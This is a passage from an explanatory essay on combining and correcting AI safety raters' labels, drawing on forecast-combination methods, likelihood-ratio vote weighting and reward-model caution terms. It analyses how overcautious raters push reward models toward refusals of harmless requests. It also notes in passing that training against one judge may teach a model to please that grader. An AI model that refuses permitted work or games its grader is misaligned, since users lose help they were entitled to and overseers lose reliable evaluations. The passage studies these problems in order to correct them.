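A simpler change is to keep the yes-or-no question and state the cost ratio in the instructions. In experiments with payoffs, people have moved their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough. Research on juries suggests that the wording matters. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviews studies of three legal standards, the strictest being "beyond a reasonable doubt". When instructions expressed the standards as probabilities, stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for the plaintiff, but purely verbal definitions did not have the intended effect.

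Telling raters to "flag anything with more than a 25% chance of harm" may therefore work better than telling them to "err on the side of caution". It should also work better than saying that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, which leaves raters to work out the threshold themselves.

People may misapply a threshold even when it is given as a number. McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, gave 67 law students a mock civil trial and tested whether adding "51%" to the phrase "more probable than not" would help them. The evidence stated a probability of 70%, 51% or 50.01%, so the students only had to compare it with the threshold. According to the study's subtitle, such evidence "still defies correct liability assignment". Safety raters have a harder task because they must first estimate the probability themselves.

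### Replacing broad terms with detailed definitions

Much disagreement about harm comes from vague words, and detailed definitions reduce it. Röttger and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups and had them judge the same 200 Twitter posts, all of which earlier raters had disagreed about. The first group gave a personal opinion on whether each post was hateful, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a one-sentence definition of hate speech. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.20 with personal opinions, 0.78 with the guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. In the pilot study described in *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), replacing a yes-or-no verdict with questions about a comment's attitude, target and content raised agreement from 0.54 to 0.69.

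In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) took this much further at Cisco. They wrote what they call a constitution for each category of harm, with required elements, exclusions, a decision procedure and worked examples. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. Three people and three language models read the same documents and judged whether the user in each of 392 test conversations intended harm. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each trio was not unanimous.

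| Category | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Nonviolent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Annotators often followed their intuition instead of the rules. The constitution for nonviolent crime covers piracy, but three of four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free. Around 100 similar requests produced a similar split, so a single rule that annotators didn't take seriously may explain much of the gap. Annotators also tended to assign a conversation to one category and ignore others that applied.

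Longer definitions also made the models more consistent with one another. On real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 cases per 1,000 with a one-paragraph definition and in 0.4 with the constitution. This 57-fold reduction is the largest improvement in the study, but it may partly reflect the models flagging less often. Fewer than 1% of the conversations in the underlying traffic involved harassment, and many of the constitution's additions tell a judge when not to flag. Two judges who never flagged anything would agree every time.

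A definition can replace annotators' many thresholds with one that is wrong. Cisco's first harassment constitution did not count political criticism of public figures as harassment. In a test against human labels, it missed 65% of harassment and wrongly flagged 1.7% of other conversations. Most of the 26 misses were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians, and all four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Revisions lowered the miss rate to 48%. Röttger and colleagues also caution that guidelines may leave out minority views if the people affected have no part in writing the guidelines.

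Breaking a policy into factual questions can shift the threshold for finding a violation, even when the policy stays the same. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented rules for office clothing, school meals, pet dogs and online comments. Under each rule, any one of three features counted as a violation. Some participants only identified which features were present, while others read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. The results should have matched, but the factual answers implied more violations. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Explaining the purpose of the questions did not remove the gap, and models trained on the factual answers produced more false alarms.

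Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh false alarms and misses equally when describing a picture, but worry more about false alarms when accusing someone of breaking a rule. They did not measure this, so it remains a hypothesis. Still, a developer who replaces the question "is this harmful?" with a checklist, as OpenAI did for its rule-based rewards, should check whether human raters become stricter when they use it.

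Even a detailed definition leaves some cases uncertain, so each Cisco constitution includes a "conservatism" level, in effect a cost ratio in words. At the highest level, judges should "only flag when all required elements are unambiguously present", so a false alarm counts as worse than a miss. Models given the same level still settled borderline cases differently. Berlin and Swanda attribute some of this to how suspicious a model is of users before it reads the conversation. A numerical threshold would make the intended costs clear instead, but a more suspicious model would still assign higher probabilities of harm to the same conversations and flag more of them.

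## Combining labels from raters with different thresholds

Raters given the same numerical threshold will still apply it differently, so a developer has to combine labels from strict and lenient raters. Economists have studied a similar problem since 1969, when John Bates and Clive Granger asked how best to combine two forecasts of airline traffic. Much of what they and later researchers found about weighting and correcting forecasts also applies to labels.

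### Weights and constants in forecasting

Bates and Granger chose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error. If two forecasters make uncorrelated errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂², the best weight for the first forecast is

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

and the other forecast gets the rest. With variances of 1 and 4, the more accurate forecaster gets 80% of the weight, and the combined error has a variance of 0.8. A plain average would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better forecaster alone.

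These weights assume unbiased forecasts. If both forecasters guess half a point too high, so does every weighted average of them. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of the field, describe how Granger and Ramanathan addressed this in 1984 by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts:

$$y = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \text{error}$$

If the regression has no constant w₀ and its weights must sum to one, it gives the same weights as Bates and Granger's method. Adding the constant also removes a fixed bias. In this example, w₀ is −0.5 if the weights still sum to one. Granger and Ramanathan recommended including the constant and leaving the weights unrestricted, whether or not the forecasts are biased.

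Subtracting a constant can't remove a bias that grows with uncertainty. The earlier forecaster with Linex loss and φ = 1.5 guesses 0.75 too high when the variance is 1 and 1.5 too high when it is 2. If both variances are equally common, the best constant to subtract is 1.125. The corrected forecasts are then 0.375 too low when the variance is 1 and 0.375 too high when it is 2.

Weighting the forecasts can sometimes remove this bias. Suppose another forecaster has the same beliefs but φ = −1. If the forecaster with φ = 1.5 gets 40% of the weight and the other gets 60%, their safety margins cancel at every level of uncertainty, because the two lean in opposite directions. If their φ values were 1.5 and 0.5, the weights would have to be −0.5 and 1.5. Independent errors in the two forecasts would then contribute five times as much variance as in a plain average. Raters who are all more cautious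 than the designer pose the same problem, since a weighted average without negative weights can't be less cautious than its least cautious member.

*Microfounded Forecasting* (Gaglianone and Issler, 2014) proposes a correction for cases in which uncertainty rises and falls with the expected outcome. Under its assumptions, a forecaster with asymmetric loss reports k + β times the expected value, so the bias can vary with the expected value. Suppose k = 0.5 and β = 1.2. The forecaster reports 2.9 when expecting 2, and 7.7 when expecting 6. Subtracting the average bias of 1.3 gives 1.6 and 6.4, each still off by 0.4. Gaglianone and Issler instead subtract k and divide by β, which recovers 2 and 6. For a panel, they apply this correction to the average forecast, using estimates of the average k and β.

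Bias may also depend on the state of the economy. In *Optimal forecast combination under asymmetric loss and regime-switching*, Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023) studied growth forecasts for 11 Eastern European countries from 2007 to 2019. Forecasters greatly overestimated growth in recessions, often underestimated it in recoveries, and were unbiased on average in expansions. A single constant term would fit none of these states well, so she derives a constant term and weights that vary with the probability of each state.

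### When the user's costs change the weights

So far the goal has been to recover the expected outcome. The person who uses a combined forecast may also have unequal costs. *Optimal Forecast Combination Under General Loss Functions and Forecast Error Distributions* (Elliott and Timmermann, 2004) found that asymmetric loss can substantially change the optimal weights when the forecast errors are skewed. According to Gaglianone and Issler, the paper argues that the weights differ from those under squared-error loss only if both the loss and the error distribution are asymmetric.

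If the errors are normally distributed, only the constant needs to change. The error of any weighted combination is then also normal, so its mean and spread describe it completely, and the constant can set the mean to any value. If different weights reduce the spread, the user can scale the mean by the same factor, which shrinks every error towards zero and can't increase the loss. A user for whom errors in one direction are worse therefore wants the same minimum-variance weights as everyone else and uses the constant to add a safety margin.

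Skewed errors change this because the weights then affect the shape of the combined error as well as its spread. Suppose two forecasters have the same error variance, but the first makes moderate errors in both directions while the second is usually a little too high and occasionally far too low. A user who is especially worried about underestimates should give the second forecaster less weight. Asymmetric errors alone need not change the best weights. Chan and Pauwels (2023) prove that, for a wide class of symmetric and asymmetric error distributions, minimising absolute error gives the same weights as minimising squared error, as long as the weights sum to one.

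The raters' costs have distorted the labels, and the designer's costs should determine what to do with the corrected result. It is simplest to handle the two separately, by first estimating the probability of harm and then applying the designer's cost ratio.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

In practice, plain averages often outperform estimated weights, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues cite the M4 forecasting competition, in which an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data and the median of four simple methods came sixth overall.

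Estimation error is the best-studied explanation. If two forecasters have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the ideal weights are 60% and 40%, which give a combined variance of 0.6, compared with 0.625 for a plain average. That advantage disappears if the estimated weight is off by 10 percentage points in either direction, which is about the typical error with 20 past forecasts from each person. Weights for a panel of 30 forecasters are much harder to estimate, because the full formula requires 465 variances and covariances.

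Ideal weights also improve little on a plain average when forecasters share most of their error. If an unforeseeable shock with a variance of 4 affects both forecasts in the example, the ideal weights give an error variance of 4.6 and the plain average gives 4.625. Elliott likewise attributes the puzzle to the small size of the possible gain.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) warns that averaging forecasts is not always safe. Researchers often screen out bad forecasts before comparing methods, which favours equal weights, and they may not emphasise cases where averaging did poorly. Adding a bad forecast can make an average much worse. If one forecaster already has the right model, a developer should try to identify that forecaster instead of searching for ideal weights. Qian and colleagues report that this is also statistically easier, and that the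 unavoidable extra error grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

A useful compromise is to weight everyone equally and then correct the average. Capistrán and Timmermann (2007), in *Forecast Combination with Entry and Exit of Experts*, regress the outcome on a constant and the average forecast. This requires estimating only two coefficients, however many forecasters there are, and it still works when people join and leave the panel, as contract raters often do.

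Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, make an even simpler correction by adding half of the average forecast's last error to its next prediction. In Bates and Granger's original airline data, the better forecast had a mean squared error of 188 and the plain average had 150. The correction reduced the average's error to 103. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, excluding 2020 to 2022, it reduced the typical error in next-quarter forecasts of unemployment, output and industrial production by 14% to 15%. The correction made almost no difference for consumer prices.

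Most of this gain depends on an error that forecasters' responses come too early to reveal, because the government has not yet published the current quarter's figures. When Liu and Vasnev replaced the missing figure with forecasters' estimates for the current quarter, the gain for unemployment fell to 5%. When they used only errors known at the time, it fell to about 1%, and the other variables improved little or not at all. A developer who corrects for raters' caution also needs timely evidence about which outputs were harmful.

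### Weighing votes by what they reveal

A label is not a number to average, but a developer can still calculate how much each vote should change the probability of harm. Chair and Varshney worked out the optimal rule in 1986 for combining yes-or-no signals from several detectors. If a rater flags a share H of harmful items and a share F of harmless ones, a vote of "harmful" multiplies the odds of harm by H/F. A vote of "safe" multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F). These multipliers are likelihood ratios, and the rule is

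$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times \text{the product of the raters' likelihood ratios}$$

Suppose 20% of items are harmful. Two cautious raters each catch 90% of harmful items but also flag 30% of harmless ones. A third, more sparing rater catches 70% of harmful items and flags 10% of harmless ones. If the cautious raters label an item "harmful" and the sparing rater labels it "safe", the majority vote is "harmful".

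The initial odds of harm are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each cautious rater's flag multiplies them by 0.9/0.3, or 3. The sparing rater's decision not to flag multiplies them by 0.3/0.9, or one third. The final odds are 0.25 × 3 × 3 × ⅓ = 0.75, or a probability of 43%. The item is more likely harmless than harmful, even though two of the three raters flagged it.

The designer's cost ratio then determines the label. A designer who minds both errors equally should mark the item safe, because 43% is below the 50% threshold. A designer with a cost ratio of 3 should mark it harmful, because the threshold drops to 25%.

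The table gives the probability of harm for each number of "harmful" votes on panels made up of these two kinds of rater.

| Votes for "harmful" | Three cautious raters | Two cautious, one sparing | Three sparing raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87% | 94% | 99% |
| 2 | 24% | 43% | 80% |
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 16% |
| 0 | under 1% | under 1% | 1% |

When two of three raters mark an item harmful, the probability that it is harmful can be 24% or 80%, depending on which raters voted. If the raters use the label sparingly, a designer with a cost ratio of 9 should flag an item even when only one of the three marks it harmful, because the 16% probability that it is harmful exceeds the designer's 10% threshold.

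On the mixed panel, it doesn't matter which two raters flagged the item. For both kinds of rater, changing a vote from "safe" to "harmful" multiplies the odds that the item is harmful by 21, so their difference in caution affects only the starting odds. Raters with similar skill and moderately different thresholds need roughly equal weights, and the developer should adjust the number of votes required to flag an item. Raters who are better at telling harmful items from safe ones should get more weight.

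This method also avoids the hardest problem in estimating cost ratios, which is finding out why a rater flags harmless items. A rater may flag 30% of them because they fear misses, overestimate the risk or misread an instruction, but all three causes have the same effect on the odds if the error rates are stable. As with cost ratios, though, an overly strict expert or the wrong share of harmful items would distort the result.

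### When nobody knows the right answers

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' error rates without gold items. Their method starts with a rough guess for each item, such as treating the share of raters who flagged it as its probability of harm. It estimates each rater's hit and false alarm rates against these guesses, then uses the resulting likelihood ratios to improve the guesses. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

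A developer can estimate raters' error rates without knowing the true labels, because those rates affect how often the raters agree. Three raters can produce eight combinations of votes, whose frequencies sum to one, so seven of the frequencies are independent. This matches the number of unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater and the overall share of harmful items. Two raters give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so many different estimates would fit the data equally well. Even with three raters, the developer has to assume that they are better than chance, because otherwise the data would fit just as well with "harmful" and "safe" swapped.

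The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent once we know whether an item is harmful. Under that assumption, it can detect that every rater has a high false alarm rate. But items vary in how alarming they look. A blunt but correct answer about drug doses may worry all three raters, and the method will count their agreement as evidence that the answer is harmful. It finds the two groups of items that best explain the votes, and the boundary between them may reflect the raters' shared idea of harm instead of the designer's.

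### Adding a caution term to the reward model

Comparisons between a refusal and an answer need a similar correction. A developer can add a term κ to the Bradley–Terry formula for each rater's leaning towards refusals. The probability that rater k prefers the refusal becomes

$$P_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{refusal}} - r_{\text{answer}} + \kappa_k)}}$$

The developer estimates the κ values and the rewards together, then scores responses using only the rewards. The κ term drops out when raters compare two full answers.

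The earlier example had equal numbers of raters with cost ratios of 1 and 9, judging an answer with a 20% chance of harm. In the units of this formula, their preferences for the refusal were −1.2 and 2.0. Pooling their choices gave the refusal a reward 0.23 higher than the answer's. If the developer fits the new model and requires the κ values to average zero, those values are −1.6 and 1.6, and the refusal's reward advantage rises to 0.4. This is the correct average of the raters' preferences, but it is further than 0.23 from the designer's preference of −0.4.

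The data can only show how cautious raters are relative to one another, because adding 1 to everyone's κ and subtracting 1 from the reward of every refusal leaves all the probabilities unchanged. More comparisons from the same raters would not help. The developer needs a fixed reference point, which the designers could provide by judging some of the comparisons themselves and entering the model as a rater with κ set to zero. In the example, the reward difference would then be −0.4, and the other raters' κ values would be −0.8 and 2.4.

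Like a constant in a forecast regression, a fixed κ for each rater would correct too much on nearly harmless prompts and too little on risky ones. The gap between raters with cost ratios of 1 and 9 is 3.2 when the answer has a 20% chance of harm but only 0.32 when it has a 2% chance. The developer could instead multiply each rater's κ by the answer's probability of harm, estimated from separate safety labels. Gold items would still be necessary, because doubling every probability and halving every κ would give the same predictions.

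The data must also record who made each choice. Raters must judge overlapping or randomly assigned prompts, because otherwise the model can't separate a rater's caution from the topic. Each rater also has to judge enough pairs of a refusal and an answer. With 25 fairly even choices, the standard error of a rater's κ is about 0.4. That is small enough to distinguish the example's raters with cost ratios of 1 and 9, but not to reliably distinguish raters with ratios of 1 and 3, whose preferences differ by 0.8. With fewer choices, the developer could pull each estimate towards the pool's average, for the same reason that forecasters often do better with equal weights.

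*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates rewards together with differences in raters' rationality, meaning how closely their choices follow the rewards. Its algorithm alternates between improving the two sets of estimates. It also gives confidence intervals for the rewards, which a developer can use to check whether a refusal really scores higher than an answer. But rationality, like the reliability factors discussed earlier, doesn't capture differences in caution. A model could include both, but nobody appears to have published a test of an explicit caution term on safety comparisons.

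### Ensembles of model judges

When models act as raters, developers can cheaply collect several scores for every response. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested how best to combine these scores. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer medical questions, using other models to score its responses against written criteria. With the same criteria and five different judges, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical test, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model.

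They then combined pairs of judges in several ways.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Average of these two | 0.307 |
| Average, ignoring responses on which they strongly disagreed | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Best ensemble | 0.364 |

The plain average did worse than DeepSeek alone, as Qian and colleagues would expect when one candidate is much better than the other. The best ensemble combined confidence weights with the filter for disagreement. The confidence weights follow the same logic as Bates and Granger's, since a judge gets less weight when it spreads its probability over several scores. However, Bates and Granger based their weights on forecasters' actual errors, and a judge can be confident and still apply the wrong threshold.

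The gain on HealthBench may come partly from the grading. GPT-4o mini scored the test and was one of the two judges in the best ensemble, so the training may have taught the model to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference of less than one question on the half of the test used for the final results.

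The experiment was about medical and scientific quality, and its methods would not treat caution the same way. The training procedure compares several responses to the same prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Uniform harshness therefore cancels out, as it does in pairwise comparisons, but a preference for refusals does not. The disagreement filter would remove many of the borderline cases where judges with different thresholds disagree. This would keep some of their scores from distorting the reward, but the model would also learn less about the cases where the designer's cost ratio matters most.

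### Where correction fails

Reweighting raters can't remove a bias they all share. If none of them recognises a coded insult, every combination of their votes will probably be "safe". The developer can use gold items to estimate how often the panel misses harm, but not to identify which of the unanimous "safe" labels are wrong. The developer needs raters with different knowledge, or has to accept a higher probability of harm for all items of that kind.

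When raters' errors are not independent, the calculated probabilities are too extreme. If the two cautious raters in the worked example always react to the same features, and so always give the same label, the second vote adds no information and the probability of harm is 20% instead of 43%. Models trained on similar data may be especially likely to make the same errors, which is a reason to choose judges from different developers, as Liu, Harrington and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues report that poor estimates of the correlations do more damage than leaving them out, so forecasters can often ignore correlations when they choose weights. A developer who needs an accurate probability has less freedom to ignore them, but can check what share of gold items with a given pattern of votes were harmful instead of multiplying the raters' ratios.

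That check requires many gold items, and so does estimating the error rates. Suppose each cautious rater wrongly flagged 6 of 20 harmless gold items, which gives the 30% in the example. Two fewer false alarms from each would raise the item's estimated probability of harm from 43% to 63%, and two more would lower it to 30%. Chance could easily produce differences of that size. A developer with so few gold items would do better to estimate one correction for the whole panel, as Capistrán and Timmermann do for forecasts, than a separate one for each rater.

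Thresholds may drift after the developer has measured them. If the two cautious raters relax until they match the sparing one, the same two-to-one vote will mean an 80% chance of harm, but a calculation using the old error rates will still give 43%. Mixing new gold items into the work and relying on recent results would help, though estimates from fewer items are noisier. Liu and Vasnev simulated a similar problem by making forecast errors suddenly less persistent. After the change, adding half of the last error to the next forecast increased the mean squared error by 11%. A correction estimated from the whole history increased it by 21%, because it still used data from before the change.
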